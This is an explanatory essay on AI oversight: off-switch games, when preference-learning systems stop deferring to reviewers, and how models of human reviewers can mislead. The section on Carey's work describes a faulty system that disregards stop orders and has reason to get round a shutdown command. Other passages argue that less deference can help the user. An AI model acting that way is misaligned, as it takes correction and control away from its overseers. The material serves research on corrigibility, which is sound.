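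A system that learns from its reviewer becomes less uncertain over time, and so has less reason to defer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in simulations where a robot inferred a person's preferences from a series of orders. The robot obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

Milli and colleagues do not regard this as a failure. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better on average by acting on what it has learned about the person's preferences. A system that has learned correctly stops deferring only where deference was worth little, but a system that has learned the wrong thing with great confidence also stops deferring.

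One remedy would be to make the system more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the system less useful. The system is most useful to the reviewer when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from exaggerating uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Many systems have the opposite problem, because their designers give them no measure of uncertainty at all. Benavoli and colleagues studied a version of the game in which the person first reveals some preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better. The system estimates the person's utilities from these choices and then decides whether to implement a new option, do nothing or defer. The person sometimes chooses wrongly between options of similar value. With free communication, the results are:

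| | System certain of the person's utilities | System uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the information outweighs the errors |

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the system learned from 30 error-prone choices. A system that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Three methods that kept a range of possible utilities deferred some of the time, and the differences between them were fairly small. So even a rough measure of uncertainty preserved some deference. Benavoli and colleagues interpret every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. That interpretation is too strong for most products, because a system can act without asking and still obey a command to stop, as when a coding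 assistant runs a command without approval but stops when the programmer tells it to.

### Whether the reviewer's decision is informative

The original off-switch game assumes that the reviewer knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a system may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares.

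In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
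|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but cannot describe the code. A user with version 1.0 refuses, since +3 and −5 average −1, and a user with version 2.0 agrees, since −1 and +5 average 2. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0, because users with version 1.0 would otherwise turn down code that works for them. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

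The assistant could solve this by telling the user which code it has. The user would then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if a system can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is one of the best policies. But communicating only part of it can make a system defer less. They construct games in which a system always defers, but almost never does once it is allowed one more possible message.

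Giving the reviewer more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Less deference can therefore give the user a better result, at least when the assistant's goals match the user's. A designer who is less sure of those goals might prefer an assistant that always asks, even if the average payoff is lower.

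*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case where the lack of communication is dangerous. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to collapse, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The action is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot proceed if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the shelf probably collapses.

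The outcome is different if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she can then infer from the question that she should stop the action. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her having priorities that make stopping worth 840. Asking about a hazard is then worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, and it is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.12. An assistant that asks about every routine command loses this advantage, since its questions do not distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. The failure also comes partly from the rules of Tong's game, in which the robot can only proceed or ask. In the original off-switch game, it could have switched itself off.

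Another objection is that the system may have a better source of information than the reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a system might then disable its off switch, consult the other source, and decide for itself. Suppose in the +10 or −10 example the system can run a test that is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system does best to follow the test even when the reviewer disagrees, so the reviewer's answer never changes the decision. A designer can't rely on the value of the reviewer's information to preserve deference once the system has a better source.

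### Whether the estimate of reliability is right

A system that underrates its reviewer defers too little. If the reviewer in the example is right 90% of the time but the system estimates 55%, the system acts at once and gets 2 instead of 5. Like a filter that hides useful suggestions, it may never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Overrating the reviewer is more dangerous when the system would otherwise have stopped. Suppose a bad action is worth −100 instead of −10. Acting at once is now worth 6 − 40 = −34, so without a reviewer the system should switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it estimates that the reviewer is right 95% of the time, deferring appears to be worth 5.7 − 2 = 3.7. But if the reviewer actually approves every good action and 86% of bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 34.4 = −28.4, because most bad actions still go ahead even though the system sought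 approval as it should.

The noisy-rational rule can easily produce this kind of overestimate, because it implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a beta of 0.1, the rule predicts that a reviewer will be right 73% of the time about an action worth +10 or −10, and more than 99.99% of the time about one worth +100 or −100. But a programmer who approves prompts without reading them will not notice that the stakes have risen, so a designer who measures beta on routine decisions may greatly overrate the reviewer on dangerous ones.

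Milli and colleagues found one method that still works when beta is wrong. Their robot infers the preferences that make the person's orders most probable. A wrong beta rescales all the estimated utilities but leaves their order the same, so the robot chooses the same action. The unchanged order does not help a system decide whether to ask, because that decision depends on how often the reviewer errs as well as on which action looks best.

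Leaving out a feature the person cares about is a more serious error than including an irrelevant one. Suppose a delivery robot's model of its owner's preferences includes speed and cost but not noise. If the owner keeps ordering it to take a slower, quieter route, the orders will look like mistakes. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

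Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten, in their simulations) regardless of its model's output. For each order, it checks whether a model trained on that order alone would have chosen the same action. A model with all the relevant features nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, and the robot then continues to obey. The test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete.

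Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that such tests rely on the rest of the system working properly. If a programming error makes a system treat two different actions as the same, the system can appear to predict the person perfectly and still always carry out the worse action. In the worst case, it fails to shut down when shutting down is the better action.

Carey's main example concerns an error in the system's model of what people might want. The system can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path, which is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the system calculates +54 instead of −50. The risky path then looks better to the system whatever the person wants, so it treats any order to stop as a mistake and carries on. In 5% of all cases, the error affects someone who loses 50 as a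 result, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. This is more than the person can gain from all the other cases, so the system isn't worth using, whatever orders the person gives.

A hard-coded shutdown command solves the problem in this example. The person orders the system to take the safe path and switches it off if it takes the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty system will have reason to get round the shutdown command if it can. Carey considers compensating the system for whatever it loses by shutting down, but in his examples this works only if avoiding the command would leave the system slightly worse off, and fails if it would leave the system slightly better off. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system, which should have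 no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but does not build one.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. If the system's model is correct, ignoring a mistaken order helps the person who gave it. But people most need an off switch when the model is wrong, and the system may be unable to tell which case it is in, because the order looks like a mistake in both.

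*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure that a preference-learning system shuts down when an attentive person would want it to. Two of them are that the person never requests shutdown needlessly and that the system knows what the person has observed, and few designers could guarantee either.

### Using a fixed rule instead

A designer can avoid estimating the reviewer's reliability by making the system always ask and always obey. In the original example, this rule earns 10p − 4, whatever the system's estimate of p. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, it earns 5, as much as a system with a perfect reviewer model. With one who is right half the time, it earns 1, while a system that knew this would act alone and earn 2. For these two reviewers, the fixed rule loses at most 1, while wrongly ignoring the reliable one loses 3. Milli and colleagues conclude that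 systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

The rule can treat orders to stop differently from approvals, because obeying a mistaken order to stop is usually less harmful than obeying a mistaken approval. A designer could have the system always obey an order to stop, and use a reviewer model only to decide when to ask and when an approval needs a second check. Some mistaken orders to stop would still block useful actions, but an error in the reviewer model could no longer lead the system to override an order to stop.

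Other researchers have tried to make deference independent of uncertainty about preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it, without inferring what the person wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system a small, fixed set of goals that includes keeping its off switch working. It proves that these goals are enough to make the system accept correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. The designer still has to specify the goals correctly, although a small set is easier to check than a full model of human preferences.

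Neither these goals nor a fixed rule of obedience improves the reviewer's decisions. If the reviewer approves everything, a system that always asks will carry out the same harmful actions as one that never asks.

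## Right predictions for the wrong reasons

The calculations about deference depend on how often a reviewer is right, not on how the reviewer decides. Two programmers may have the same record even though one reads every line of a change and the other looks only at which files it touches. A model could predict both programmers' decisions well without describing how either one makes them.

Psychologists ran into this problem when they began fitting formulas to clinicians' judgments. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, described such formulas with a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Similarly, a paramorphic model reproduces a clinician's judgments, but this doesn't show how closely the model resembles the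 clinician's thinking.

Suppose a clinician's judgments match the sum of two test scores, X + Y, where neither score is negative. They match √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, because the two expressions are always equal. The expressions describe different steps, but no number of judgments could provide evidence for one over the other. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. He considered this limit acceptable because he thought a formula that predicts well is description enough for scientific purposes.

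Hoffman also compared formulas with people's own accounts of how they made their judgments. Two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then rated them all again several days later. For one of them, a weighted sum of the nine items predicted the ratings better than the person's own repeat ratings did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). But when Hoffman asked both people to divide 100 points among the nine items by importance, this person's points differed noticeably from the formula's weights. The formula predicted the other person's ratings less well, but its weights agreed closely with that person's points.

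Another participant, a psychologist who rated people's sociability, described an elaborate method in which some scores mattered only in pairs and extreme scores counted most. Hoffman built a formula to match this description, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. The psychologist may also have used the elaborate method, which a weighted sum happened to approximate.

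### Models that did better than the clinicians

Goldberg (1970) found in *Man Versus Model of Man* that a model imitating a clinician can diagnose patients better than the clinician. He used ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. About half the patients had already been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

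Goldberg modeled each psychologist as the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models averaged 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist they imitated. Most kept their advantage on new patients. Even models built from only 86 profiles beat their psychologists on the other 775 in 72% of comparisons.

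The improvement was small, and neither the psychologists nor their models were very accurate. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, so a designer who has the right answers should generally model those instead of the reviewer. Goldberg proposed his method for cases where the right answers are unavailable, as they often are when people review AI outputs.

### The lens model

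The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik first developed for perception, explains how an imitation can do better than the original. In this model, a person cannot observe the truth directly and has to judge it through cues, as if through a lens. The cues are the 11 test scores for a clinician, and might be the length of a change, the files it touches and its test results for a programmer. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of research using the lens model, traces its mathematical form to a series of papers from 1964. These treat a person's judgment as a weighted sum of the cues plus an error. Treating the truth the same way gives the lens model equation:

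r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts it.
- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts them.
- G is the correlation between these two weighted sums. It is high when the person weights the cues in roughly the right way.
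- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judgments contain some knowledge that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0.1. The first part of the equation is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504 and the second is 0.1 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.043, so the judge scores 0.547. The linear model of the judge always follows its own weighted sum, which makes Rs equal to 1 and removes the second part. Its score is G × Re = 0.63.

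The model gains accuracy by leaving out the judge's inconsistency. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on different days, for reasons unrelated to the patient. But the model also leaves out whatever the judge knew beyond a weighted sum of the listed cues, which might include a telling combination of scores or, outside a controlled experiment, something that wasn't on the list. In the example, C would have to be about 0.29 for the judge to do as well as the model.

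Goldberg's data show both effects. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The model gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost about 0.05 by leaving out useful knowledge, which accounts for its small advantage. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, much of their inconsistency cancelled out and Rs rose to 0.89. The averaged ratings scored 0.35 and a model of them scored 0.33. A designer who already has many ratings of each case may therefore gain no accuracy by modelling the group, although the model would still save the raters' time.

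A model of a reviewer removes only the reviewer's random mistakes. If the reviewer trusts every change that comes with a lot of tests, regardless of what those tests check, the model will reproduce that mistake.

### Why the exact weights hardly matter

These results seem to suggest that a model extracts an expert's knowledge and leaves out the noise. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes how he and a colleague tested this idea. They built sums in which each cue had a random weight with the correct sign. They made 10,000 such sums for each of five data sets and compared the average result with the judges, models of the judges, and a sum that weighted every cue equally. The table shows each method's correlation with the truth.

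| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Meehl's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

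The models did better than the judges in all five cases, but random weights did better than the models in three, and equal weights did better than the models in all five. Most of the advantage therefore came from applying a weighted sum consistently, not from the experts' particular weights. Weighted sums tend to give similar results even when their weights look quite different. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

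Experts contribute by knowing which cues to look for. Dawes cites a study in which doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. This suggests that a designer should ask reviewers what they look for, even if a formula will combine those cues.

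The ellipses show that a model can fit well without matching the underlying rule. The experimenters had set each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the products. This formula had no separate term for any single feature, but a simple sum of the three had a correlation of 0.97 with the values. A weighted sum could fit the judgments of Hoffman's psychologist just as easily, even if the psychologist used the elaborate method exactly as described.

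Dawes knew of one published exception to the pattern of models beating judges, a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the models of them. Many of the financial ratios used as cues had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models did better than the officers. Whether a person or a model predicts better can therefore depend on how the designer presents the cues to the model.

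### What a weighted sum leaves out

Later work on Meehl's data identified part of what the clinicians knew that the weighted sums missed. Ganzach (1995), in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, found that formulas fitted the clinicians' ratings better when they included scatter, a measure of how far a group of scores spreads around its average. Suppose one patient scores 60 on two scales associated with psychosis, and another scores 80 on one and 40 on the other. An equally weighted sum treats them alike, but the formulas with scatter predict that clinicians would tend to rate the second patient as more psychotic, because that patient's scores are more spread out.

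The clinicians had good reason to do this. Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis, even if others were absent. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, showed that scatter also helped predict the diagnoses themselves. He added two measures of scatter to the best available weighted sum and tested the result on patients whose data he had not used to fit it. The correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one group of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Clinicians who gave more weight to scatter also tended to have a higher C.

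The clinicians' accepted rules had been much less useful. Ganzach reports that Goldberg tested 65 nonlinear rules in common use, and only one had a statistically significant link to what the weighted sum had missed, which is no more than chance would produce. Ganzach found the scatter rules by studying the clinicians' judgments instead.

The small average gains of 0.02 and 0.04 can hide cases that matter a great deal in reviewing. For example, a code change may have clear documentation, thorough tests and one serious security hole. In a weighted sum, the good features can outweigh the hole, but a competent reviewer who notices it would reject the change.

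### Stopping at the first warning sign

A reviewer might not combine the evidence at all. The psychologist Dhami compared how well weighted sums and a rule called the matching heuristic predicted magistrates' bail decisions. Under this rule, a magistrate checks a few considerations in a fixed order and refuses unconditional bail at the first one that points towards refusal, so later considerations can't outweigh it. If none points that way, the magistrate grants unconditional bail. The matching heuristic predicted the decisions better than the weighted sums did.

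Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, got a different result. Critics had objected that Dhami's comparison was unfair because the heuristic had one more adjustable number than its rivals, so Leiser and Schatzberg tried several versions of each type of model. They built the models on some of their 639 traffic-court cases and tested them on others. The weighted sums did only slightly better than the heuristic, which used a fraction of the information. The cases came from two judges, who both declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

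It may be impossible to tell from a reviewer's decisions alone how the reviewer made them. Suppose a programmer rejects any change that touches a security module, lacks tests or alters a public interface. The programmer could check these points in order and stop at the first problem, or check all three, count the problems and reject the change if there is at least one. Counting is a weighted sum with equal weights, but both methods produce the same decisions.

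The two methods differ in what the programmer reads. A programmer who stops at the first problem never looks at the tests of a change that touches the security module. If the agent fixes the first problem and resubmits the change, the programmer may reject it again for another problem that was there all along, which will surprise a designer who took the first rejection as a full assessment.

To find out which method a programmer uses, a designer needs evidence about the steps, such as which files the programmer opens and in what order. Researchers have also asked people to describe their reasoning. Some recorded clinicians thinking aloud and turned the recordings into computer programs structured as branching sequences of questions. In one experiment, 31 people each made 45 decisions about whether to buy a stock and then explained how they had decided. Models based on their explanations reproduced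 the decisions better than weighted sums did.

This result seems to conflict with the poor match between stated and fitted weights in one of Hoffman's participants. Perhaps people can report which questions they asked more accurately than they can quantify the importance of each answer. Either way, a designer can treat a reviewer's explanation as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts new decisions.

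### The security module

Suppose a programmer rejects every change to a security module and approves everything else. Changes to that module happen to be long. The model's designer recorded the length of each change but not which files it touched, so the model learns to predict that the programmer will reject long changes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 past changes touch the security module. Of these, 95 are long, compared with 45 of the other 900. The model correctly predicts 95 rejections and 855 approvals, so it is 95% accurate. Always predicting approval would be 90% accurate. If the designer tests the model on more changes of the same kind, it will be about as accurate.

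Then a new version of the agent starts dividing its work into short changes. The next 1,000 changes again include 100 to the security module, but only 5 of those and 9 of the others are long. The model correctly predicts 5 rejections and 891 approvals. Its accuracy falls only to 89.6%, but it predicts approval for 95 of the 100 changes the programmer would reject. If the system skips the question whenever the model predicts approval, those 95 changes go through without review.

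The old data contained enough evidence to avoid this. In 50 cases, the change was either a short one to the security module or a long one elsewhere, so length and location predicted different decisions. In all 50, the programmer's decision depended on whether the change was to the module. If the designer had recorded which files were changed as well as the length, a regression (the standard method for fitting a weighted sum) would have found the right rule.

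Hoffman worked through a similar problem, in which someone judges a student's intelligence from high-school results and ignores the father's IQ, although the two are closely related. He showed that the ignored item gets no weight as long as the formula also includes the item the person actually used. For the programmer, the weight on length is proportional to

r(length, decision) − r(module, decision) × r(length, module)

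where each r is a correlation. Since the decision depends entirely on the module, r(module, decision) is 1 and the other two correlations are equal, so the weight on length is zero.

This method fails if every change to the module is long and every other change is short. Length and module then carry the same information, so the designer can't estimate their separate weights from the data. The designer would have to show the programmer a short change to the module or a long change to something else. Asking the programmer might also work, since a rule like "never touch the security module" is easy to state.

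Even a model that includes the module may not include the programmer's real reason. Perhaps the programmer rejects these changes because the module has no automated tests. The improved model would then be accurate until someone added tests, after which it would predict rejections that no longer happen. The model has to include the parts of the programmer's thinking that depend on things likely to change, but it doesn't have to be a complete account.

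### The dispute over Centaur

Much larger models raise the same question. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a language model on people's choices in psychological experiments. The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports training data from more than 60,000 participants, who made over 10 million choices in 160 experiments. It describes the model as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words, and presents such a model as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition.

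*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that this confuses behaviour with cognition. Centaur includes no mechanisms by which people think, so the paper argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour and away from a theory of the mind, however well it predicts people's choices. Hoffman would have agreed that prediction does not reveal the mental process, but he was more willing than these critics to call a predictive formula a description.

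Part of the debate concerns the two-step task, an experiment designed to distinguish between ways of deciding. A participant's first choice usually leads to one of two situations and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. Suppose a first choice leads to the less likely situation and the participant wins. A participant who repeats whatever was rewarded will make the same first choice again, while one who plans ahead will switch, because the other first choice leads to that situation more often. Most people mix these two strategies or stay close to one of them.

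Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the task by itself and found a mix of strategies similar to human participants'. This is stronger evidence than accurately predicting the next choice, since the model had to produce a whole pattern of behaviour that psychologists use to tell the strategies apart. But the training data came from people who used these strategies, so a model could reproduce the patterns without planning.

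*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another critique, points out that the two-step task has no list of correct answers for scoring a person or a model. It instead uses the nearest available baseline, a learning model built for this task and fitted to human choices. Centaur's average error in predicting people's choices was 0.51 on a logarithmic scale where perfect prediction scores 0 and guessing between two options scores 0.69. A model that gave each choice people made a probability of about 0.60 would have the same error. Some of this error may be randomness that no model could predict, and some may come from differences between Centaur and the way people decide.

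The main disagreement is whether a model that predicts behaviour in enough different situations must resemble the process behind it. Varied data rules out many wrong explanations. For example, if a programmer rejects changes to the security module, and those changes are usually long, a model might wrongly learn that the programmer rejects long changes. Data with many rejected short changes to that module would rule this out. However, a large model might learn a separate shortcut for each kind of experiment, and some different processes produce identical behaviour in every situation.

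If a designer only needs predictions, the critics' objection matters less than whether the training data resemble the cases the model will have to predict. Psychological experiments may have little in common with approving commands on one's own computer, so even a model trained on a wide range of them would need to be tested on actual reviews.

### When a wrong account does harm

A wrong account of how reviewers decide does no harm if the designer needs only to predict the decision and new cases still resemble the old ones. Developers presumably don't consider their editor's version number when deciding whether to accept a code suggestion, but a filter that uses it to predict acceptance can still save them time. The version number would no longer help predict acceptance once every developer had the same version.

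A model can misdescribe how a person decides and still make better decisions than that person, as it did for most of Goldberg's clinicians. But his correlations average over all cases, so they are a poor measure of performance on rare ones. Suppose a programmer rejects a change because a colleague is about to replace the whole file. A model without that information will approve it. If this happens once in 500 changes, it will hardly affect any overall measure of accuracy, but catching such cases may be the main reason for having a person review the changes.

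The explanation for the programmer's decisions matters more when the designer wants to change something. If the designer of the code-review system believes that the programmer dislikes long changes, they will naturally tell the agent to keep its changes short. The programmer would be no more willing to accept changes to the security module, but length would no longer indicate which changes affect that module. The model's accuracy depended on that link, so acting on the model would make it fail.

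A wrong explanation of a reviewer's decisions can also spoil an attempt to correct their feedback, because models that make the same predictions for every past decision can differ on what the reviewer would have decided with better information. For the same reason, the weights in a successful formula are poor evidence of what the reviewer values. The programmer in the example doesn't object to long changes, although the fitted model gives length all the weight.

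## Telling what a reviewer wants from how a reviewer errs

Suppose a programmer approves a harmful command. If they understood the risk and accepted it, the approval shows what they want, and the designer has nothing to correct. If they misread the command, the system should act on what they would have decided after reading it properly. To correct a reviewer's feedback, the designer therefore has to work out which parts of the reviewer's behaviour reflect their aims and which reflect mistakes, and a single approval is consistent with many answers.

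*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. But a model in which impatience is the only possible bias might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that relied on this model might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

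### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle how to make the split. They describe a person using three things. The policy is what the person would do in every possible situation. The reward is a function that says how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward into the policy, and it contains all the person's skill, haste and bias:

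policy = planner(reward)

A reviewer's policy is the full list of which requests they would approve and which they would reject. Their reward is what they want, and their planner is how they get from that to a decision. An observer sees only the policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with the policy if together they produce it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward is compatible with every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. More observation would not help, since their proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

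Take a reviewer who approves safe commands and rejects harmful ones. At least four descriptions fit:

- The reviewer wants safe commands to run and harmful ones to stop, and chooses well.
- The reviewer wants nothing at all and follows a fixed habit.
- The reviewer wants only to press the buttons they do in fact press.
- The reviewer wants harmful commands to run and safe ones to stop, and gets it wrong every time.

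The last three descriptions predict exactly the same decisions as the first, though nobody would take them seriously. A system that tried to serve the reviewer in the fourth description would run the harmful commands. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, some compatible reward makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible under any reward.

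### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

Several plausible descriptions of a reviewer can fit the same record. Suppose a programmer has approved 198 of an agent's last 200 commands. They may be careful and tolerant of risk, careful and working on safe tasks, or approving commands without reading them. The two rejected commands may have been unusually risky, or they may be the ones the programmer happened to read.

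Suppose each command brings a benefit of 1, and a careful programmer approves when that benefit is larger than the chance of damage times the resulting loss. A risk-tolerant programmer might face a 1% chance of losing 20, so approving is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A programmer with safe tasks might face a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000, so approving is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Both approve, and so does the programmer who doesn't read the commands, who might also lose 1,000 if damage occurred.

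Now the agent proposes a command with a 3% chance of damage.

| Programmer | Decision | Value of running the command | Suitable response from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, tolerant of risk | Approve | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | Ask less often |
| Careful, with safe tasks | Reject | 1 − 30 = −29 | Skip routine questions but keep asking about risky commands |
| Clicking without reading | Approve | 1 − 30 = −29 | Don't rely on the approval; add another check |

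Fitting a model to the 200 decisions could produce any of these answers. More data would help here, because the three programmers would act differently next. The risky command separates the second programmer from the other two. To separate the first from the third, the designer could propose a harmless test command that appears to carry a 50% chance of damage. The risk-tolerant programmer would reject it, since 1 − 10 is −9, and the one who doesn't read would approve it.

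But suppose the programmer approves the test command. The designer will conclude that the programmer didn't read it, although they may have read it and wanted the damage. The designer dismisses this possibility by assuming, without evidence from the approvals, that people seldom want their own files destroyed.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists generally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, doesn't pick out the true pair of wants and errors. Preferring the simplest theory therefore may not rule out the reviewer who fails at everything.

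Their argument starts with any pair of planner and reward that produces the policy. A short addition to the pair's program, which runs the planner on the reward, turns it into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns that into a program for one of the absurd pairs, such as "wants nothing and follows this policy". If the simplest pair takes a million characters to write and the two additions take a hundred in total, the absurd pair takes at most 1,000,100. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes a few characters, so a reviewer who wants harm and always fails is about as simple to describe as one who wants safety and succeeds. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

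This shows that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest, but the true pair could still be slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, though they offer arguments rather than a proof. The true pair has to specify which habits are biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's can change with the order of the questions. Nobody has yet found a simple method for inferring aims from behaviour.

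These arguments are weaker than the first part. A description can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. The laws of physics and the starting state of the universe contain more information than a list of events, since they also determine what would have happened under other conditions, yet many people expect them to be the shortest description of those events. The true planner and reward might likewise be the shortest description of a person's behaviour. Even then, a designer would have to distinguish a reviewer's aims from their exact opposite by a difference of a few characters in program length, and would have no practical way to find the shortest program.

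### Modest assumptions that would be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since behaviour alone can't support these judgements, people must share assumptions they did not learn by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Each one favours some planner-reward pairs over others that predict the same policy.

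The online essay *Normative assumptions* works through one such assumption, that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Someone is given a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. Under the assumption, they prefer the sword. They could still be a hopeless liar who wanted the sword, tried to hide it and failed. But if they also try to get the sword whenever they can, a single rational planner explains both their actions and their words, while the liar explanation needs a more complicated planner. Once the assumption is in place, simplicity can therefore help choose between the explanations.

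A designer could apply the same idea to a programmer who approves a command and undoes its effects ten minutes later, by treating the reversal as evidence of a mistake. This would distinguish a programmer who doesn't read the prompt from one who accepts the risk, because only the first would often reverse approvals that turned out badly for reasons visible in the prompt. The designer could also assume that people don't want their own work destroyed, that a decision made after long thought is closer to the person's aims than a quick one, and that nobody reads a long command in half a second.

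All of these have exceptions. The essay notes that someone thanking a formal relative for a present may not mean it. A programmer may undo a change because the plan has changed, or approve a long command instantly because they have seen it before. The designer could list the exceptions, but a long list brings back much of the original difficulty. The essay suggests asking people when their expressions of regret are genuine, but this also assumes that they answer correctly.

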